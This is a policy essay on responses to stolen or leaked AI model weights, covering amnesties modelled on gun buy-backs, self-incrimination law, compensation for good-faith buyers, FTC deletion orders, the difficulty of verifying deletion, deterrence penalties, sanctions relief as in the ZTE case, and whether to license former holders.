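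The response did Mistral little harm, because the model was old, and it won the company some goodwill. But users had to guess what they were allowed to do. A company that built a product on miqu would have had no licence, yet Mistral would have found it awkward to sue after its chief executive had joked about the leak. A developer that tolerates a leak should state what it is tolerating, such as private experiments, and that nobody has gained a right to the weights.

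Neither model would count as a frontier model today. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that LLaMA beat GPT-3, a model from 2020, on all 20 tasks in the comparison, but OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 within weeks of the leak. Training the largest LLaMA took roughly 5 × 10²³ operations, less than 1% of the threshold in California's SB 53. Anyone can now lawfully download models far better than LLaMA or miqu. The two leaks show that a file can spread within days and that a developer may do best to move on, but they aren't evidence that moving on would be safe with a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

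### What gun amnesties have brought in

People who come forward with a copy of the weights can tell officials where it came from and who else has it. Gun amnesties are the closest large-scale test of how to encourage them. After the Port Arthur massacre of April 1996, Australia banned self-loading rifles, self-loading shotguns and pump-action shotguns, and gave owners twelve months to hand them in for money. Owners surrendered about 640,000 guns for about A$304 million, an average of A$475 each, according to the Australian National Audit Office's *The Gun Buy-Back Scheme* (1997). The new laws and the buy-back cut the number of guns in civilian hands by almost a third, according to the Associated Press's *Australian amnesty nets 57,000 firearms and rocket launcher* (2018).

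The government paid because most of these owners had bought their guns lawfully. But people also brought in guns that had been illegal all along, and federal officials wrongly told the states that they could pay for those too. The Northern Territory paid A$460,000 for 22 aircraft cannon. The auditors estimated that at least A$7.5 million went on weapons and parts that the law didn't cover, and Parliament had to amend the law afterwards. The auditors pointed out that the government could have protected the owners of illegal guns from prosecution without paying them.

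New South Wales pays only lawful owners in the gun buy-back it began in November 2026. Licence holders get up to A$1,000 for each legal gun, and they handed in 1,949 in the first month, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). The state had limited owners to four guns each, according to The Straits Times' *Australia's New South Wales to start gun buyback spurred by Bondi attack* (2026).

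Paying for leaked weights would be much worse than paying for illegal guns, because anyone could download a copy just to sell it to the government.

Australia's 2017 amnesty is a better model because the government offered no payment. People handed in 57,324 guns over three months, according to the National Firearms and Weapons Policy Working Group's *National Firearms Amnesty 2017 Report* (2017). They registered 33,044, sold 4,106 to dealers or other owners, and gave up 20,174 for destruction. Officials aimed the amnesty at guns that people should have registered or surrendered after 1996, and didn't expect many from criminals. Australian intelligence had estimated that the country had more than 260,000 illegal guns, so the amnesty reached at most about 22% of them.

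The protection from prosecution covered people carrying an unregistered gun to a drop-off point, but police could still prosecute someone if they found the gun at home during an unrelated search. The maximum penalty was 14 years in prison, according to WRVO (2018).

In a voluntary survey of 743 gun amnesty participants, 53% gave the chance to register the gun as a reason for taking part, 28% a sense of responsibility, and only 11% a wish to avoid charges. The respondents weren't a random sample, and 72% already had a gun licence, but the results suggest that an amnesty attracts more people if some of them can keep what they have. Letting some holders keep model weights would require a licence from the developer.

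Amnesties can also encourage people to wait for the next one. One owner in the state of Victoria had kept two military carbines and two rifles since the 1980s, missed the 1996 buy-back, and was waiting for another chance to hand them in. Delay does more harm with weights than with guns, so an amnesty for weights should reward quick reporting, for example by protecting anyone who reports a copy within 14 days of learning where it came from.

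The effect of any amnesty is hard to measure. New Zealand ran a buy-back and amnesty after the 2019 Christchurch attacks, and NZ Herald reported that the country's auditor-general found the scheme too difficult to judge without knowing how many banned guns remained. Officials would learn even less from counting surrendered copies of a model, since each person could keep another copy. They could better judge an amnesty by whether it had led them to a seller or a previously unknown group of users.

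A public promise would be enough for ordinary people who downloaded a leaked model. Prosecutors could announce that they won't charge anyone who deletes the file by a certain date and hasn't passed it on or used it to commit a crime. Investigators then wouldn't have to process fifty thousand individual forms. The developer should promise not to sue on the same terms, because prosecutors can't waive the developer's claims. A company would need an individual agreement, in which it also explains how it got the weights.

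### Registration and self-incrimination

A government might prefer to order every holder to report its copy. In the United States, such an order could fail against individuals, because the Fifth Amendment protects people from having to give evidence against themselves. The Supreme Court dealt with a similar law in *Haynes v. United States* (1968).

The law required owners of machine guns, short-barrelled shotguns and some other weapons to register them. Owners whose guns had been made, imported and transferred according to the rules were exempt, so the duty fell mainly on people who had already broken the law or had got their gun from someone who had. They had to give their name, their address and the place where they kept the gun, and officials could pass this information to the police. The Court held that a proper claim of the privilege against self-incrimination was a full defence to charges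 of failing to register a gun or possessing an unregistered one. It refused to save the law by limiting how the authorities could use the information.

Congress then rewrote the law, giving existing owners 30 days in late 1968 to register their guns without having the information used against them. After that, only lawful makers, manufacturers and importers could register new guns, and a seller had to register each transfer before handing the gun over. Prosecutors couldn't use registration information as evidence of an offence committed before or at the time of filing.

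In *United States v. Freed* (1971), a case about unregistered hand grenades, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the amended National Firearms Act. It refused to extend the privilege against self-incrimination to crimes a person might commit later.

A similar rule for weights could stop prosecutors from using a holder's report as evidence against him, while leaving him liable for what he does afterwards. If he reported a copy in March, prosecutors couldn't use the report to prove that he had knowingly bought it in February. They could still use other evidence to prove that, and could charge him if he sold the copy in April. The report should be confidential, so that the holder can't present it as an official registration.

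Congress could also follow the second half of the gun law and put the duty to record copies on lawful parties. A developer would record each copy it places with a customer or hosting partner, and anyone with an unrecorded copy would have to explain it. In *Freed*, the government didn't have to prove that the defendants knew their grenades were unregistered, because nobody would expect owning grenades to be innocent. A model file looks like any other download, so a law on weights should punish only people who knew, or had reason to know, that their copy was unlawful.

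American companies have no privilege against self-incrimination, so Congress could require them to report. That would cover the holders most likely to obey, including companies that bought a copy in good faith.

### Compensation for careful buyers

A company that bought weights in good faith may lose a product it has paid for and built on. Trade-secret law bars the company from using the weights once it learns of the theft, but doesn't compensate it. The 1995 UNIDROIT Convention on Stolen or Illegally Exported Cultural Objects is a possible model for treating such a buyer. It requires anyone holding a stolen painting to return it, even if they bought it innocently. The buyer is entitled to fair and reasonable compensation, but only if they didn't know, and couldn't reasonably have been expected to know, that the painting was stolen, and can prove they took proper care when buying it.

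To decide whether a buyer took proper care, a court looks at things like the price, who the parties were, and whether the buyer checked any reasonably accessible register of stolen objects. The convention also asks for reasonable efforts to make the seller pay. It doesn't apply to software, and neither the United States nor Britain has joined it.

The test of care would work well for weights. A careful buyer would ask the seller for a licence from the developer, contact the developer to confirm it, and check the files' hashes against any published list of hashes for stolen weights. A price of $200,000 for a model that cost $200 million to train should make the buyer suspicious. The convention puts the burden of proof on the buyer, which is sensible because the buyer has the emails and contracts.

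Deciding who should pay is harder. The owner of a stolen painting may be willing to pay something to get it back, but a developer that pays for deletion gets only a promise. The seller should pay if the authorities can find him. If they can't, the government could cover a careful buyer's cost of moving customers to a lawful model, up to a fixed limit. It shouldn't refund the purchase price, because a thief could then sell the weights to a friendly company and share the refund.

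### Orders to delete a model

Courts can already order deletion. The EU's trade-secret directive lets courts order the destruction of electronic files that contain a trade secret, and American judges can order a holder to take steps to protect a trade secret. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has gone further by making companies destroy AI models built from improperly obtained or used data.

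The best-known settlement requiring a company to delete models is with Everalbum, a photo-storage company. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had misled users about face recognition and used some of their photos to train it. In 2021 the company agreed to delete the photos of users who had closed their accounts, along with any models or algorithms it had developed from users' photos. In 2022 the FTC reached a similar settlement with WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data from a diet app. In 2023 the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete its face-recognition images and the algorithms built from them, and to tell other companies to do the same.

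These orders rely heavily on the companies' own word. Everalbum had 90 days to delete the affected models and confirm to the FTC, under penalty of perjury, that it had done so. The FTC can ask for records and interview staff. A company that violates an order risks a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation. But the orders don't provide for inspectors to search every server and drive.

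That may be enough for a known American company with a business to protect. The company also had little reason to keep the old model secretly, because it could train another one on lawful data. A holder of frontier weights can't replace them, so it would be much more tempted to hide a copy.

The FTC's orders are most useful for their broad wording, which covers models developed "in whole or in part" from the data as well as the data itself. An order about stolen weights should likewise cover fine-tuned and compressed versions, backups, and any model the holder distilled from the stolen one. Otherwise a company could delete the original and keep selling something nearly as good.

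### Why no search can prove deletion

A 750-gigabyte model fits on a one-terabyte portable drive that weighs less than a phone, so inspectors who find nothing can't be sure no copy exists. The holder might have encrypted the file, split it between several accounts or left it with a friend.

Suppose a company lists 20 offices and data centres, and officials think it equally likely that it has one hidden copy or none. If a copy is at a site they search, they have a 90% chance of finding it. There is also a 40% chance that any hidden copy is somewhere not on the list. If inspectors choose n of the 20 sites at random, their chance q of finding an existing copy is:

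q = (1 − 0.4) × 0.9 × n/20

If they find nothing, the chance that there is still a hidden copy is:

P(copy | nothing found) = (1 − q) / (2 − q)

| Sites searched | Chance of finding a copy if it must be at a listed site | Chance of finding it with a 40% chance that it is elsewhere | Chance that a copy exists after a search that finds nothing, with the same 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 14% | 46% |
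| 10 | 45% | 27% | 42% |
| 20 | 90% | 54% | 32% |

Searching all 20 listed sites therefore lowers the chance of a hidden copy only from 50% to 32%. If officials were sure that any copy was at one of these sites, the same search would lower the chance to 9%. In this invented example, most of the remaining doubt comes from unlisted sites, where an informant would help more than a search.

Hiding more copies makes it easier for inspectors to find one but harder to find them all. If the company has put two copies at different listed sites and inspectors search ten sites, they have a 71% chance of finding at least one copy but only a 19% chance of finding both. Officials who find a copy should therefore treat the company's whole account as unreliable, even if the company then produces the file willingly.

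### Substitutes for proof

Since officials can't prove deletion, they have to make keeping a copy risky and unprofitable. They can start with sworn statements from the people who would know about a copy, such as the chief executive, the head of engineering and whoever ran the servers. Unlike a promise from an anonymous extortion group, a false sworn statement exposes the person who signed it to prosecution for a separate crime, which may be easier to prove than the original theft. That risk also gives an engineer a reason to refuse to help hide a copy.

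An independent monitor can then watch the company for a while. The monitor should be able to interview staff alone, read the logs of large file transfers, and compare the company's chips and cloud bills with the work it reports. A mismatch would reveal a large training run or a public service, but an eight-chip server could easily escape notice. The monitor can also send the developer's secret triggers to the company's later products to check whether they are based on the stolen model.

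The monitoring period should depend on the model. If free models catch up in less than a year, two years may be enough for an ordinary model. A model with an unusually dangerous skill needs longer, because the skill is no less dangerous once better models exist.

Penalties for later discovery need to be large. If V is what a hidden copy is worth to the company, p the chance that anyone discovers it, and F the penalty, keeping the copy doesn't pay when:

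p × F > V

If a hidden copy is worth $30 million to a company and the chance of discovery is 20%, the penalty must be more than $150 million to deter the company from keeping it. Rewards for informants might raise the chance to 50%, and a penalty of just over $60 million would then be enough. The company should put the amount of the penalty in escrow, an account controlled by a third party, so that the authorities can still collect it if the company goes bankrupt or moves its assets before they find the copy. The penalty does little to deter a state, or a company whose government will pay it.

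### Lifting sanctions and the ZTE settlement

A government that has imposed sanctions on a holder can offer to lift them. Parties on the US Treasury's sanctions list can ask for removal by arguing that the reasons for listing them no longer apply, or by proposing changes such as replacing managers. In January 2019 the Treasury removed the Russian aluminium company Rusal after Oleg Deripaska cut his stake in its parent company from about 70% to below 45% and the companies agreed to audits and regular reports. Deripaska himself stayed under sanctions.

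A committee of officials from several departments can add a company to the Entity List by majority vote, but can remove one only by unanimous vote. Any department that doubts a holder has changed can therefore block its removal.

ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, made a deal with American officials that shows how such a settlement can fail and how officials can strengthen it. In March 2017 ZTE admitted illegally sending American technology to Iran and accepted penalties of $1.19 billion, $300 million of which it would have to pay only if it broke the deal. It also told the Commerce Department that it was disciplining the staff involved. In April 2018 the department announced that ZTE had lied and had paid those staff their full bonuses. The department imposed a seven-year ban on American companies supplying ZTE. Because ZTE depended on American chips, it had to stop its main operations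 within weeks.

Under a new settlement in June, ZTE paid $1 billion, put another $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and accepted a department-chosen compliance team for ten years. The department lifted the ban in July but could bring it back if ZTE broke the terms.

The threat worked because ZTE couldn't replace its suppliers, and some companies that hold stolen weights couldn't replace theirs either. The escrow account and the compliance team are worth copying. But a promise to delete weights would be harder to check than ZTE's promise about discipline. The authorities could check that promise against payroll records and letters to employees, but no such record would show a copy of the weights on a hidden drive.

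ZTE also had political help. In May 2018, Trump said publicly that he was working with Xi to get the company back into business, and complained that too many jobs in China had been lost. The Senate voted to restore the ban, but Congress dropped that provision from the final law. A holder of stolen weights with a powerful government behind it might therefore expect a better deal than its conduct deserves. Congress could reduce this risk by deciding, before any case arises, the minimum terms for lifting sanctions over stolen weights.

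Lifting sanctions gives the holder no right to the weights, so the announcement should include a non-prejudice clause.

### The case for a licence

Only the developer, or a court that lets an innocent user continue for a fee, can make further use lawful. When software companies find that businesses have used unlicensed copies, they often settle by charging for the past use and selling the businesses licences. An AI developer could do the same with a holder of its weights.

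The best argument for later permission is that a licence puts the copy under rules. The developer can require the holder to run its filters, protect the files, keep logs and report misuse, and can end the licence if the holder breaks the terms. The holder's customers also don't suddenly lose a service. The public may well be safer with a licensed copy in a known place than with a company that secretly keeps the weights after claiming to have deleted them.

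A licence also makes it harder for the holder to deny having the weights. The holder has to identify its copies, let inspectors see them and accept a court's authority to settle disputes. If it later runs an undeclared copy, the developer can sue for breach of contract as well as theft.

### The case that it rewards theft

A company that expects to get a licence if it is caught stealing a model has less reason to buy one at the start. Suppose a lawful licence costs L and the authorities discover a share q of thefts. Buying is cheaper on average only if a company that gets caught pays more than L/q in total. If a licence costs $20 million and the authorities discover one theft in four, that total has to exceed $80 million. The figure would be higher if the company had already earned money from the stolen model.

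The developer may well accept less. Once the weights are out, $25 million and some control over them may look better than a lawsuit in a foreign court. But a low settlement encourages thefts from other developers, who have no say in the deal. A government can correct this by adding a fine that brings the total above L/q. The calculation doesn't work for an unreleased model, because no lawful customer could buy it at any price. The developer should refuse to license such a model to anybody who stole it or knowingly bought it.

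A licence can also be a disguised ransom. An extortion group could offer to keep the weights private if the developer let it use them for free. Lawful competitors would have reason to complain, since they had to pay for a licence or train their own model.

### When a licence might be acceptable

These arguments apply to different holders. A good-faith acquirer didn't plan to exploit a later licence, so giving it one encourages few thefts. It should pay the normal price from the date it learned the weights were stolen or leaked, and lose the option of a licence if it kept using the model in secret. A company that knowingly bought a copy should get a licence only after it has paid damages and fines, named the seller, handed over evidence and removed the managers responsible.

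In both cases the developer should already sell licences for the model to comparable customers, and should agree freely, not because someone has threatened to publish the weights. The holder must not have passed copies on. The licence shouldn't excuse past use or bind prosecutors, and it should end automatically if anyone finds an undeclared copy. If the holder is abroad, the developer may need an export licence.

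No government is known to have adopted a scheme like the one below, which applies these conditions to the main kinds of private holder.

| Holder | Protection from prosecution | Money | Later licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of the public with a leaked copy | Yes, after prompt deletion, if they haven't passed it on or misused it | None | Only on terms open to everyone |
| Good-faith acquirer | Yes, for reporting the copy | Limited moving costs, if it checked the source | Yes, at the normal price |
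| Company that knowingly bought a copy | Only in return for strong evidence against the seller | None | Only after full penalties, and never for an unreleased model |
| Insider who took the weights | A lighter sentence for leading police to the copies | None | No |
| Extortion group | A lighter sentence for members who do the same | None, apart from rewards for informants who weren't involved in the theft | No |

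A developer should have to tell the government before signing any licence with a former holder. Officials can then check whether the holder is under sanctions, add a fine if the price is too low, and warn other developers about the seller. They should publish the main terms once it is safe. Otherwise, other companies will hear only that a thief got a licence and not what it cost.
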